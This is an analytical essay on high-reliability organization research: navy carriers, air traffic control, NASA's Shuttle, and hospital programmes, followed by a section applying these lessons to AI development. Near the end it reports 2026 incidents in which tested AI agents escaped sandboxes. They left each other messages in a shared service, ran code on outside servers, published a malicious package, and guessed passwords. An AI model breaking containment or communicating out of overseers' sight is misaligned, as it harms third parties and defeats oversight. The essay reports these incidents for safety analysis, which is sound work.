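A rule that lets a sailor stop a landing, or a controller ask for help, works only if people know it and are willing to use it. Rochlin and colleagues found that a carrier replaces almost its entire crew about every 40 months, so the Navy has to keep teaching such rules. They credited constant training and the Navy's shared culture for the carrier's continuing to work well despite this turnover. Many later writers have treated culture as the main lesson of the Berkeley studies.

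### How a changing crew keeps its skills

Crew members come and go a few at a time, even during a deployment, which avoids the disaster of replacing everyone at once. If each sailor stayed exactly 40 months and arrivals were evenly spaced, 2.5 per cent of the crew would change each month. At any moment 10 per cent would have been aboard for less than four months and 70 per cent for more than a year, so most newcomers would have experienced colleagues to learn from. Rochlin and colleagues thought that only a major refit broke this continuity.

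A ship's turnover also overstates how much experience the Navy loses. Many chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, spend long careers in one specialty and move between similar ships. When a chief with 15 years' experience transfers from one carrier to another, the move adds to the turnover of both, but the fleet keeps the chief's experience. Many officers have served on other carriers too, though in other jobs. The researchers noted that most officers become proficient in an assignment but move on before they are expert in it. They did find expertise among experienced pilots and senior chiefs, so the carriers rely on long practice more than the turnover figure suggests.

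The researchers described the carrier as "one gigantic school". Schools on shore teach only the basics, and most training takes place aboard. A typical lieutenant commander, a mid-ranking officer, is learning one job while training juniors for theirs and preparing for the next posting. A newly arrived officer may have only a few weeks to absorb what the crew knows.

The Navy's written flying procedures have been called a "book of historical errors". They forbid actions that have ended badly before, but give little guidance on how to make the whole ship run well. One senior chief said of them, "You have to know it, but it rarely helps when you really need it." Such procedures help prevent component failure accidents, which tend to repeat, but they are a poor defence against normal accidents because they cannot list interactions that nobody has yet seen.

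Rochlin and colleagues went further and argued that turnover itself makes carriers more reliable. Young officers arrive with new ideas, old chiefs argue for tradition, and together they keep re-examining details that a settled crew would take for granted. People who transfer also carry lessons from ship to ship, often as "sea stories". The researchers admitted that ships often lose improvements before they can build on them, and that an officer with a gift for some task may never do it at sea again. Nobody can tell from these ships whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, because the Navy rotated all their crews.

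### The ship with the shortened work-up

Before a deployment, a carrier's crew goes through a training period called a work-up. The crew spends weeks handling aircraft one at a time, then many more weeks with gradually more of them on deck, until it can launch and recover them in quick succession.

Naval culture was evidently no substitute for practice on a particular ship. One of the Berkeley researchers watched a new Nimitz-class carrier come out of the shipyard. It had the Navy's ranks, rules and traditions, but its first crew could not park aircraft effectively. Part of the trouble was the scale model for planning the deck. It sat at right angles to the real deck, which made the two hard to compare, and it blocked the aircraft handling officer's direct view of the deck.

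The nearest thing to a natural experiment came when the Navy cut one carrier's work-up by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. Because the cut was not a response to anything the crew had done, the case is more informative than a comparison between a good ship and a bad one. The crew got through the exercise, but at visibly higher risk, and the referees had to make allowances in their evaluation. Officers and sailors were openly unhappy with their own performance.

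The case is weak evidence that training matters. The crew had less practice but also had to train in harder conditions, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The researchers reported what they saw and gave no count of errors. Even a count from one ship might not have shown whether the shorter work-up made a difference. At the group's estimated rate, a deployment would produce two or three collisions on deck. If the shorter work-up had doubled that to five, chance would still have been a reasonable explanation, because an ordinary ship would have five or more in about one deployment in nine.

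The episode also points to a drawback of naval culture. Rochlin and colleagues called the Navy a "can-do" organization, reluctant to admit it is not ready until the situation is "far into the red zone". That attitude probably helped the crew finish the exercise, but it can hide how dangerous an exercise has become. Sailors on the Truman described much the same attitude after the ship's collision in 2025.

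### Controllers and dispatchers who stay

Air traffic control and the electric utility, unlike the carriers, rely on stable teams. Controllers seldom left, apart from the 1981 strike, and even their equipment rarely changed. This stability weakens the argument that turnover helps carriers by preventing complacency. If turnover explains the carriers' good record and stability explains the controllers', the researchers could have explained a good record either way and have not shown that either matters. Long practice by the people in the most skilled jobs is a simpler explanation, because chiefs, controllers and dispatchers all have it.

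The dismissal of about 11,400 striking controllers in 1981 removed a great deal of experience from the air traffic system, so it was a rough test of how much long careers matter. La Porte (1988), in *The United States Air Traffic System*, reports that the system handled 73.5 million aircraft in 1980 and 75.0 million in 1986, and that domestic airlines had 0.22 accidents per 100,000 flying hours in both years.

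But many airline accidents have nothing to do with controllers, and the FAA had restricted traffic after the strike. La Porte also wrote that controllers were now working continually at or near full capacity. That strain may not show up in the accident rate for years. The figures suggest that an organization can survive losing most of its experts if it can cut the workload while it trains new ones, which a carrier in a war could not do.

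### Learning when a large error is unaffordable

These organizations cannot learn their main task by having disasters, so they try to make their mistakes where they do little harm. Carrier crews plan the deck on a scale model, where a jam harms no one. Landing signal officers grade every landing and review it with the pilot, and by 1987 they were also practising on simulators. The researchers watched a drill in which the bridge crew had to cope with simulated casualties. The air bos'ns, specialists who supervise aircraft handling, catapults and arresting gear, had recently formed an association that met every year to exchange information and hear formal papers.

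According to Rochlin and colleagues, Navy ships also tend to change a proven method only after some unit has demonstrated and documented an improvement at sea. In the 1980s, sailors still recorded data from sophisticated radars with grease pencils. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022), in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, note that a mix of old and new equipment let crews keep working without electricity and kept their manual skills in practice. However, a ship that waits for proof will be slow to adopt a change that would have saved lives.

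Organizations can learn from small errors only if people admit to them. Dekker and colleagues report that members of these organizations were unusually willing to report errors and possible failures, and that their superiors rewarded them for it. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* describes a sailor who received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, even though the report grounded all the aircraft.

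Air traffic control was much less forgiving. La Porte wrote that controllers lost their jobs if they moderately broke the spacing minimum three times in their careers. A controller with two such errors therefore had a strong reason not to report a third. If air traffic control was as reliable as the Berkeley group believed, reliability does not require reporting without blame, at least in the form the carriers practised. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a later study of air traffic control, also found a gap between the theory and practice.

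### What the researchers mean by culture

Culture here means the beliefs and habits that members of an organization share and teach to newcomers. It differs from structure, which includes who reports to whom, how many people do a job and what equipment they have. On a carrier, much of the culture is visible in uniforms, codes of conduct and a specialized language. Rochlin and colleagues observed that people who stray too far from its norms become "foreigners" and soon find themselves outside the group.

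Rochlin later gave a narrower definition of safety culture, which Dekker and colleagues quote. It is roughly a shared belief that an operation can stay safe, built from experience of anticipating trouble and held by people who still expect surprises. This describes a good crew's attitude well, but it does less to explain a good record. A crew that has only been lucky can also believe it will stay safe, and it can sincerely expect surprises without being ready for them.

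In 1993 Weick and Roberts tried to explain how a shared outlook might prevent accidents on a flight deck. They called it "collective mind" and defined it as "a pattern of heedful interrelations of actions in a social system" (quoted in Psych Safety's *Collective Mind in Organizations*). Each person keeps in mind how everyone's work fits together and adjusts their own part accordingly. For example, a sailor working without heed might just clear an arresting wire as quickly as possible, while a heedful one would also notice how close the next aircraft is and whether a colleague is standing in the way.

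The Sustainable Minerals Institute's *What do we really know about HROs?* (2021) retells Weick and Roberts's example of a bos'n in charge of the deck who got up an hour early every day to imagine how particular crew members would respond to the schedule and to one another. Weick and Roberts concluded that the more heedfully people work together, the better they can understand unexpected events and correct small errors.

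This plausibly explains how a dozen people listening to the same radio traffic catch a wrong setting, but Weick and Roberts used the flight deck to illustrate the idea, not to test it. Without a separate measure of heed, an observer can infer its presence from smooth operations and its absence from an accident. The bos'n's habit also depended on knowing individuals, whereas Rochlin and colleagues thought a ship had to depend as little as possible on particular people. Staggered replacement may reconcile the two, since a bos'n would always know most of the crew.

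### From fieldwork to five habits

In 1999 Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld gave a general list of five habits. They argued that together these habits produce "mindfulness", in which people notice fine distinctions and can act on them.

| Habit | What people do |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat a small lapse or near miss as a sign that other parts of the system may be weak, and distrust long success |
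| Reluctance to simplify | Seek different views of a problem, for example by rotating jobs or hiring people with unusual backgrounds |
| Sensitivity to operations | Work together to keep an up-to-date picture of everything that is going on |
| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to contain and recover from surprises, often through informal groups that form around a problem |
| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank |

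Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work* describes the first habit as assuming "that each day will be a bad day". Dekker and colleagues add that people in these organizations even believe that success makes future success less likely. If a system's risk is constant, this is wrong as a statement about probability, because a safe year doesn't change the risk in the next. But it makes sense as a warning if success leads people to relax or managers to cut the safety margin.

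The fifth habit has two names, which reflect a change in the research. "Deference to expertise" describes how people should behave, while "under-specification of structures", the other name given in Lichtner and Westbrook's *Collective Mindfulness and Processes of Sensemaking*, describes how an organization is built.

The early Berkeley papers were largely about structure. In 1990, Roberts listed the ways one organization coped with complexity and tight coupling. A culture of reliability is only one item on the list, which Dekker and colleagues reproduce. The others include redundancy, continuous training, jobs designed to keep functions separate, direct sources of information and bargaining between units. The 1999 paper was instead about what people in such organizations notice and how they think. Weick and Sutcliffe then applied these ideas to ordinary companies in *Managing the Unexpected*,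 where they told managers that operating "mindfully" would help prevent crises such as product failures and sudden falls in earnings.

A general list is easier to use than a description of an arresting-gear crew, but it leaves out the staff the habits require. A ship can have a dozen people listen for mistakes only if it can spare them. The Sustainable Minerals Institute points out that when Weick and Sutcliffe wrote their book, nobody had put the five principles into practice and evaluated them in any measured way. It also notes that the two thought an organization needed all five, which many who borrow from the list overlook.

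Psych Safety reports that Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld also intended the habits as an answer to Perrow. They argued that mindfulness helps people understand complexity and loosens tight coupling. The argument has some merit. If two aircraft are closing at 11 miles a minute, a controller who notices them 33 miles apart has three minutes to act, and one who notices them at 11 miles has one. But the alert controller is using slack that the spacing rules and sector size already provided. Alertness would have helped the operators at Three Mile Island much less, because they had so little time and their instruments were misleading.

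### Does culture cause the good record?

The Berkeley researchers had no failed organizations for comparison, and they knew the organizations they studied were reliable before they described the culture. This makes it easy to interpret a brusque order as discipline and a long argument as healthy doubt. An investigator might describe the same behaviour as bullying and confusion after an accident.

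Discipline and staff selection varied along with culture. The Navy can train sailors around the clock, punish disobedience and remove people who do not perform, and the FAA and the utility selected their staff carefully. Strict selection alone could produce both careful attitudes and few errors, even if the attitudes did not reduce errors. According to Dekker and colleagues, La Porte concluded in 1996 that the traits the group had found might be necessary for high reliability but were not sufficient. Even calling them necessary goes beyond the evidence, because three successful organizations can share many traits that did not make them succeed.

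In 1987, when the Soviet Union was preparing a large carrier, Rochlin and colleagues proposed one comparison. They expected the Soviet navy to need several work-ups of two or three years each, because it had a more rigid structure, less training on the job and no tradition of large carriers. They wrote that it would also lose lives while learning unless it was remarkably lucky. To their credit, this prediction could have been proved wrong, but the comparison would not have isolated the effect of culture because the Soviet ship, aircraft and procedures would also have been new.

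The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. The Navy already had strict ranks, discipline and a strong culture in 1954, so these cannot explain the fall by themselves. Better aircraft, the angled deck, new procedures and a smaller fleet probably all contributed.

According to La Porte's figures, the accident rate of domestic airlines fell by about 95 per cent between 1940 and 1986, from 4.2 to 0.22 per 100,000 hours. The rate for general aviation, which is mostly private and business flying, fell by about 92 per cent, from 108.4 to 8.6. Private pilots do not belong to a high-reliability organization, yet their accident rate fell almost as steeply. Air traffic controllers help many of them, so the two groups are not fully separate, but better equipment and weather information could account for much of the improvement in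 both.

### Attempts to measure the effect

The psychologist Reason (1997) attributed a larger effect to culture in these industries than anyone else has. He wrote that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 between the world's airlines, from one in 260,000 to one in 11 million. Airlines fly similar aircraft and train their crews to similar standards, so he thought differences in safety culture probably explained most of the gap.

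Reason inferred the role of culture after setting other causes aside, and he did not measure culture itself. Chance could also produce some of the spread in airlines' accident rates. If 100 airlines all had the same true risk of one fatal accident in two million flights, and each made 500,000 flights, about 78 would have no fatal accident and about 22 would have at least one. Two or three of those 22 would have two or more, an apparent risk of at least one in 250,000, which is slightly worse than that of the worst airlines in Reason's comparison.

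A better study would measure culture first and count accidents afterwards. AeroSafety World (2008) describes a survey based on high-reliability principles. The magazine also gives Roberts's list of typical traits of high-reliability organizations, which includes open reporting, continuous training and trust between workers and supervisors. Such a survey can show how people regard safety where they work, but researchers would need later accident records to test whether the answers predict accidents. The FAA's *Safety Culture Assessment Continuous Improvement in Aviation* acknowledges that organizations may not be equipped to establish clear links between safety culture and safety outcomes.

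Serious accidents are so rare that such a study would have to be very large. The Navy has averaged about one Class A flight mishap per 100,000 hours. If squadrons with a good culture had half the mishap rate of the others, and each squadron flew 5,000 hours a year, researchers would need about 700 squadron-years of flying in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They could get this by following, for example, 70 squadrons of each kind for ten years.

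Counting small errors instead of accidents would give researchers far more data, but a good culture also changes how many errors people report. Psych Safety cites a 1996 study by Edmondson in which better-led hospital nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open about them. A unit that made 20 errors and reported 10 would look worse than one that made 40 and reported 5. Researchers can avoid this problem where machines record the errors, as radar does when aircraft come too close together.

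Even a strong correlation would leave the direction of cause uncertain. Bisbey (2019), in *Safety Culture*, suggests that a safety culture may develop partly as employees learn from the results of their actions. A squadron that has had no accidents for years may trust its leaders for that reason, and would then score well on a survey because it had been safe. Surveys repeated over several years could help show whether the trust or the safety came first. Weick and Sutcliffe published their own questionnaires for measuring mindfulness, but a literature search cited by the Sustainable Minerals Institute found no organization seeking high reliability that had used them.

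### When design is called culture

Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, argues that when similar organizations behave differently, companies and regulators prefer to talk about culture and so neglect how each is organized. Unlike the original Berkeley studies, her own research compared organizations within one industry. She observed four nuclear plants, including Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon, and found that staff at some often departed from formal arrangements while staff at others rarely did. She traced the difference to the plants' organizational design, which made rule-breaking more likely at some than at others.

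Her study concerned informal adjustments, not accidents, and four plants are a small sample. She also recognizes that some adjustments make work safer. But her explanation leads to different remedies. Managers can try to change workers' attitude if carelessness is why they break a rule, but this will achieve little if following the rule would make the job impossible, and managers then need to change the rule, the schedule or the number of staff.

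The crew of the new Nimitz-class carrier struggled to park aircraft. More practice would have helped, and so would turning the deck model by 90 degrees, but a visitor who saw the difficulty might have concluded that the crew lacked heed or sensitivity to operations.

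## The conditions these organizations enjoyed and attempts to copy them elsewhere

The sailors, controllers and dispatchers the Berkeley group studied worked under unusual conditions. A carrier crew can train constantly because the Navy pays for months at sea, and its written procedures are useful because earlier crews did much the same job. In the title of a 1996 article, La Porte called such organizations "unlikely, demanding and at risk". A hospital or a space agency that adopts their practices without having similar conditions may benefit much less.

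### What the Berkeley group reported

La Porte and Consolini wrote in 1991 that people in these organizations knew nearly everything technical about their work and that the technology had become stable and well understood. According to a summary by Leveson and colleagues, La Porte and Consolini also found that leaders prioritized both safety and performance, and that everyone agreed on these goals.

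La Porte gave a longer list in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), where he asked what the agency would need to run hazardous missions for decades. He included exceptional technical skill, a constant search for improvement, and rewards for people who report errors, even their own. He also thought these organizations needed outside "watchers", such as congressional committees and investigating boards. But he did not want safety to crowd out the work, because NASA also fails if its spacecraft never fly.

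In a note to his chapter in the NASA (2006) volume, La Porte advised readers to generalize with care. The findings came mainly from three types of organization, with only a few cases of each, and nobody knew how many similar organizations existed.

According to Bourrier, an organization qualified for the group's label only if its work was dangerous and the public insisted that it operate without serious failure, because a single failure could end the whole industry.

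Carriers don't fit that description well. The deck disasters on Forrestal, Enterprise and Nimitz killed 176 people within 14 years, and the United States kept its carriers. Pacific Gas and Electric went on supplying power after its guilty plea over the Camp Fire. The public evidently tolerates some terrible failures when it has no ready substitute for the service.

The watchers were also weaker than they appear in the list. Near Washington, nobody counted the close encounters in the FAA's radar data until after the January 2025 collision. Watchers can prevent an accident only if they see the near misses beforehand and have the power to act on them.

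Money is less prominent in the group's lists, but the practices depend on it because overlapping checks require extra people and constant training requires time at sea.

### Where knowledge runs out

Leveson and colleagues think these conditions explain most of the organizations' success. If engineers know almost everything about a system, they can list its hazards and use ordinary methods to remove or guard against them. Perrow's problem arises when nobody can predict how the parts will interact. This is true of most hazardous systems, because people rarely wait decades for full knowledge before using a technology.

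Stability also has drawbacks. According to Leveson and colleagues, American air traffic control stayed essentially the same for 30 years because the authorities could not introduce new technology safely, which limited how much traffic the system could carry. A company with competitors could not go that long without changing. The outage of 13 November 2026, which began when a contractor replaced an old copper connection, suggests that the authorities had reason to be cautious.

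The objection is strong against offering the Berkeley cases as a general answer to Perrow, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the practices, because knowing how to do something safely doesn't ensure that people do it. The Navy knew how to secure the connecting pin in the Truman's arresting gear, for example, but its maintenance staff didn't secure it. Practices that catch such lapses are worth having even if they do nothing about hidden interactions, since Perrow himself says component failure accidents are more common.

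### What the move to jets cost

The Navy's change from propeller aircraft to jets is the best evidence that carrier technology was not settled. A jet first operated from an American carrier in 1946. Jets landed faster than the aircraft they replaced, and early jet engines responded slowly when a pilot needed power to go round again. The flight deck was still straight, so a pilot who missed the arresting wires ran into a barrier that protected the aircraft parked ahead. In the 1950s the Navy adopted the angled deck, the steam catapult and a mirror system that helped pilots judge their approach.

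Rochlin and colleagues thought crews had to learn these changes at sea. The changes came slowly, but for years crews flew aircraft that nobody fully understood how to operate from a ship.

The Navy could absorb heavy losses while it learned to use jets. On 26 May 1954, hydraulic fluid from a catapult exploded aboard the USS Bennington and killed 103 men, which hastened the change to steam catapults. The Navy lost 776 aircraft that year, more than two a day. That total covers all naval flying, including training on shore and flights in older aircraft, so only some of the losses came from learning to use jets.

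Carriers therefore did not always have the stable technology that the Berkeley group found in the 1980s. But the jet transition is poor evidence that high-reliability practices make new technology safe, because the Navy learned partly from crashes. Carrier crews in the 1980s could avoid learning by trial and error partly because earlier crews had already made many of the errors. An organization that must avoid even one serious accident cannot gain full knowledge this way.

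Some of the improvement also came from design, as Leveson and colleagues would expect. The angled deck made missing the arresting wires much less dangerous, whereas more training could only have made such misses rarer.

### Safety as the mission or a limit on it

Leveson and colleagues distinguish organizations whose mission is safety from those that must stay safe while doing something else. Air traffic controllers' main job is to keep aircraft apart, so putting safety first is relatively easy for them. A chemical company exists to make chemicals and would have to close its plants to put safety before everything else.

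They treat peacetime carriers much like air traffic control, because the flying is for training and the captain can cancel it in bad weather. This understates the peacetime conflict between safety and other goals. Even in peacetime, the Navy crowds the deck to carry more air power, and it once cut two weeks from a crew's training to save money. Combat makes the conflict worse, as the Truman's losses showed.

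Controllers must also keep traffic moving. Near Washington, approach controllers asked for a lower arrival rate but didn't get it. Passengers would have noticed the delays from fewer arrivals at once, but they could not see the danger of carrying on. La Porte and Consolini may well have heard everyone agree that safety and performance both mattered, but such agreement means little until the two conflict.

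Pacific Gas and Electric's mission was to supply power, and avoiding fires was a constraint on how it did so. Its customers could not easily switch suppliers, yet it left a worn hook on a transmission tower for about a century. A lack of competition can leave a utility with money for safety, but it does not ensure that managers spend the money on safety.

Competition makes the choice harder because a careless rival can look safe for years. Suppose a careful company has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, and a rival that spends less on checks has a 2 per cent chance. After ten years, the careful company has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record and its rival an 82 per cent chance. Customers and investors would usually see that both companies had clean records and that the rival charged less.

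Budget cuts have a similar effect inside an organization. The saving appears in this year's accounts, and the accident, if it comes, may happen under another manager. La Porte addressed this problem in his work on "institutional constancy", an organization's ability to keep its commitments after the people who made them have left. He put a generation of managers at 10 to 15 years and thought the least studied part of the subject was how organizations stay highly reliable over several generations.

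### Why NASA was a different case

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the external fuel tank had struck a wing during launch. According to *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* (Boin and Schulman, 2008), the accident investigation board used the high-reliability organization as its benchmark and concluded that NASA lacked the characteristics that could have prevented the disaster.

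Boin and Schulman think the board misapplied the Berkeley research. In their view, NASA's human spaceflight programs had never been high-reliability organizations and could not have been. Schulman was a member of the Berkeley group, and Bourrier notes that the group never counted NASA as a high-reliability organization.

NASA lacked several of these conditions. Its technical knowledge was still incomplete after more than 20 years of Shuttle flights. Engineers had known for two decades that foam came off the tank, but they still did not fully understand why. The Shuttle had more than 4,000 parts in the most critical categories. Dulac and colleagues report that at any time NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force, which let the Shuttle fly with problems that nobody had fully resolved.

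They also had few flights to learn from. The Shuttle flew 24 times before the Challenger disaster in 1986, then 87 times safely between that disaster and Columbia's last mission. A deployed carrier handles 87 landings in about two days. By the 3/n rule, 24 flights without a disaster are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as one in eight per flight, and 87 with a chance as high as one in 29.

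Engineers and managers nevertheless took reassurance from each success. In her chapter of the NASA volume, Vaughan calls the result the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept as normal what the design rules forbid. The rules allowed neither damage to the rubber O-rings in the boosters nor foam strikes on the spacecraft. When engineers first saw such damage, they calculated that the design could tolerate more, and that decision became a precedent. They thought they had solved the problem if the next flight had less damage, but if the damage recurred, it began to look routine.

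The NASA volume also describes how engineers judged the foam strike while Columbia was in orbit. They used Crater, a computer model from 1966 based on tests with small objects. The foam was 640 times larger than anything within the model's valid range. Crater predicted that the foam would break through the heat protection and expose the wing beneath. The engineers knew the model had limits but didn't know how to correct for them, so they dismissed the result as too pessimistic.

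Here the case against the Berkeley practices is less clear than Leveson and colleagues suggest. A team that treated small signs of trouble as warnings, the first of the five habits, might have investigated further when a doubtful model gave an alarming answer. This habit would not have told the engineers whether the wing was damaged, but it could have changed which possibility they favored while they were unsure. It would also have been easier to act on before launch, when the Shuttle could stay on the ground, than in orbit, when the crew eventually had to come home.

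NASA, however, was under financial and political pressure to launch often. Its budget and goals could change sharply from year to year, and frequent launches helped it justify its funding. Before the accident, managers gave Shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station. Vaughan writes that managers stopped flights to repair clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not delay them to study an ambiguous problem thoroughly.

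NASA's experience shows what can happen when these conditions are missing, but not which of them mattered most, because the Shuttle combined new technology, few flights, unstable budgets and public acceptance that spaceflight is risky. To separate the conditions' effects, a researcher would need to study organizations that lacked only one or two of them.

### High-reliability programmes in hospitals

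Hospitals have been the most eager to adopt the Berkeley ideas. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has proposed that every health care institution adopt high-reliability principles. Bourrier connects this interest to *To Err Is Human*, the Institute of Medicine's 1999 report on preventable deaths in hospitals. She also notes that "high reliability" had become a marketing label, which organizations wanted for their public image as well as for their safety.

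Myers and Sutcliffe write in *High reliability organising in healthcare* that programmes to copy these organizations are common, but that little is known about how well they have worked. Sutcliffe helped write the original list of five habits, so she had good reason to report success.

Their main example is a study by Rotteau and colleagues of "Caring Safely", a set of measures at a Canadian hospital. The researchers observed staff and interviewed people from several professions. They found that much of the programme had taken hold, especially among nurses. Staff reported more attention to possible failures and to what was happening around them, but much less progress in letting the person with the most expertise decide.

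Some rejected the vocabulary altogether. "We definitely don't have a reluctance to simplify," one said. Myers and Sutcliffe blame shallow training and a habit of dismissing ideas from outside medicine. They may be right, but a nurse with six patients also has good reason to want simpler procedures. People on a carrier learn such habits over months of shared work, whereas many hospital programmes teach them mainly in a classroom.

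The study describes how people at one hospital understood a programme, but doesn't show that fewer patients were harmed. Myers and Sutcliffe compare medicine unfavourably with American commercial aviation, which cut deaths by 95 per cent in two decades. But aviation also had better aircraft and warning systems, so its progress doesn't show how much a hospital would gain from the five habits.

Comparing one hospital before and after a programme would also be inconclusive, because managers often act after a bad year. Suppose 100 hospitals each average ten serious errors a year. By chance alone, about eight of them will have 15 or more in a given year, and those eight will average about 16. If they then start a safety programme, their average will probably fall by nearly 40 per cent the next year, to about ten, even if the programme does nothing.

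In a better trial, researchers would enrol many hospitals, randomly choose which start first, and compare them with those still waiting. Outside reviewers would count injuries from patients' records instead of relying on staff to report them. Researchers would also have to record other changes, such as in staffing, because otherwise they might attribute a fall in injuries to a new attitude when extra nurses had caused it.

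Hospitals also differ from the Berkeley cases in ways that training cannot remove. Leveson and colleagues point out that doctors often have to trade one risk for another, since withholding a treatment can be as dangerous as giving it. A surgeon therefore can't decide whether to operate just by putting safety first. Doctors also know less about a particular patient than a carrier crew knows about its arresting gear.

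Hospitals also face less outside scrutiny. Myers and Sutcliffe observe that hospitals commonly leave the analysis of medical errors to their own clinicians, whereas nobody would let flight crew investigate an air accident alone. Because patients usually die one at a time, even a large number of preventable deaths may attract less attention than a single air crash.

The practices should transfer best to hospital tasks that, like setting the arresting gear, have a right answer that a second person can check, such as matching a blood transfusion to a patient or counting instruments after an operation. They are much harder to apply to diagnosing an unusual illness, because the second doctor may share the first one's mistaken assumption.

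### Conditions to check before copying the practices

An organization that wants to borrow from the Berkeley cases can compare its own circumstances with theirs. None of the three operations always met all of these conditions.

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Nearly complete technical knowledge | Staff can explain almost every fault and surprise of the past year, and the number they cannot explain is falling |
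| Stable technology | Crews repeat the main task many times between major changes to equipment or procedures |
| Affordable practice | People can make and correct realistic mistakes where nobody will be seriously hurt |
| A safe state | Staff can stop or slow the work at once without creating a new danger |
| Agreement that survives conflict | Managers have cut output or missed a deadline because of a warning, before any accident |
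| Protected money and staff | Training, maintenance and spare capacity survived the last budget cut or the last push from a competitor |
| A public that will not accept failure | One serious accident would probably cost the organization its licence, its funding or its leaders |
| Watchers with access and power | Independent outsiders see near misses as they occur and can force a change before an accident |

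## Whether AI development meets the same conditions

AI companies are obvious candidates for the Berkeley group's lessons because their systems can do serious harm. In 2026, several of these systems broke into other organizations' computers during tests. But an AI company may be testing a model that nobody has run before, whereas sailors, controllers and dispatchers work with machines that people have used for decades.

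### Proposals to copy high-reliability organizations

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that people always use AI within some organization, so in high-risk work the people and the software together must function as a high-reliability organization. Dietterich concludes that designers should build the five habits into AI systems, for example by combining different models so that they are less likely to share an error. He also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable, and that AI systems should monitor the people they work with for overconfidence and complacency and have the power to halt operations.

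He illustrated the second lesson with face recognition. In 15 trials by South Wales Police, the software correctly picked out 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms were wrong. Officers with time to check every alarm could still use it safely, but an officer with a body camera, facing somebody who may be armed, could not use the same software safely because there would be no slack for checking.

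*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites Roberts's 1990 work for the claim that an organization can sometimes stay safe despite unreliable components if it actively manages their known limitations. The claim is appealing for AI development because AI models are unreliable components. But it is harder to apply there because developers are still discovering how their models fail, whereas carrier crews knew how an arresting wire could fail.

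Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, are more pessimistic about AI companies. They argue that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, for four reasons: pressure to release products, reassurance from past success, information that never reaches the people who could act on it, and overseers who lose their independence. They take these mechanisms from Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that these cases can show how drift happens but not how often, because all three ended in disaster. The Berkeley group had the opposite problem because it chose only successes to study.

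The practices these organizations use may also not suit AI development. An air traffic controller finds out within minutes whether two aircraft had enough room, but a researcher may learn only months later that a training method taught a model to cheat. An expensive practice that does not suit the work can become a formality, and people who skip it without consequences get used to skipping it.

### Training, testing and running a service

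How well AI development meets these conditions depends on the part of the AI company. The company first trains a model. In a late stage of training called reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks in artificial environments, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Staff then test the model, and if they are satisfied, the company runs it as a service for customers.

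Running an AI service is more like the Berkeley cases than training or testing a model is. Staff who run a service operate the same model day after day, with established safeguards, and can compare today's problems with last week's. Testers are trying to find out what an unfamiliar model can do, and they often remove safeguards to measure its full abilities.

After its models broke into outside systems in July 2026, OpenAI measured how readily they would compromise computer infrastructure during a test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI had therefore used its strongest protections on the models it knew best.

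### Four companies whose models broke out

Companies usually test a model's hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers. The model works as an agent, carrying out a long task with software tools, and has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. From July to September 2026, four companies disclosed that models had entered real organizations' systems during testing.

| Company | How its models got out | How the company found out |
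|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They exploited unknown flaws in a service that supplied software to the sandboxes | A security alert on 19 July, after earlier signs in May and June |
| Anthropic | A contractor's test environment had an open internet connection | Its own review of past tests, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | The same fault at the same contractor | The contractor says it notified all affected companies in late July |
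| Google | The same fault at the same contractor | The same notice |

OpenAI had several chances to stop its incident early. Agents that were supposed to work separately were leaving one another messages in the software service. In late May, one team saw some of these messages, as well as forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. A security team repaired it and testing resumed, but the people in charge of the repair did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. Within days the agents were exchanging messages again. They later ran their own code on 41 servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

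The contractor in the other three cases was Irregular, which runs cybersecurity tests for AI companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes these incidents to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The Claude models were wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour.

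Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that Meta's incident had exactly the same cause. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that a Google model guessed a password at one company and used login details it found in public at two others. One contractor's mistake defeated containment at three competing companies, which makes it a common-cause failure.

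Nobody noticed the Anthropic break-ins while they were happening. The company found three of them in July, when it searched 141,006 past test runs, and the two victims it could reach had not noticed them. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff discovered in August while collecting records for outside investigators. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a much wider search, of roughly 481 million records, had found nothing else as serious.

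The companies did learn from one another. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search, and Anthropic found a fault that also affected its competitors. The Navy's air bos'ns hoped to achieve this kind of learning with their annual meetings. But the companies' learning depended on one company's decision to publish. The public heard about Google's case only on 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular told the companies.

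### How well developers understand their models

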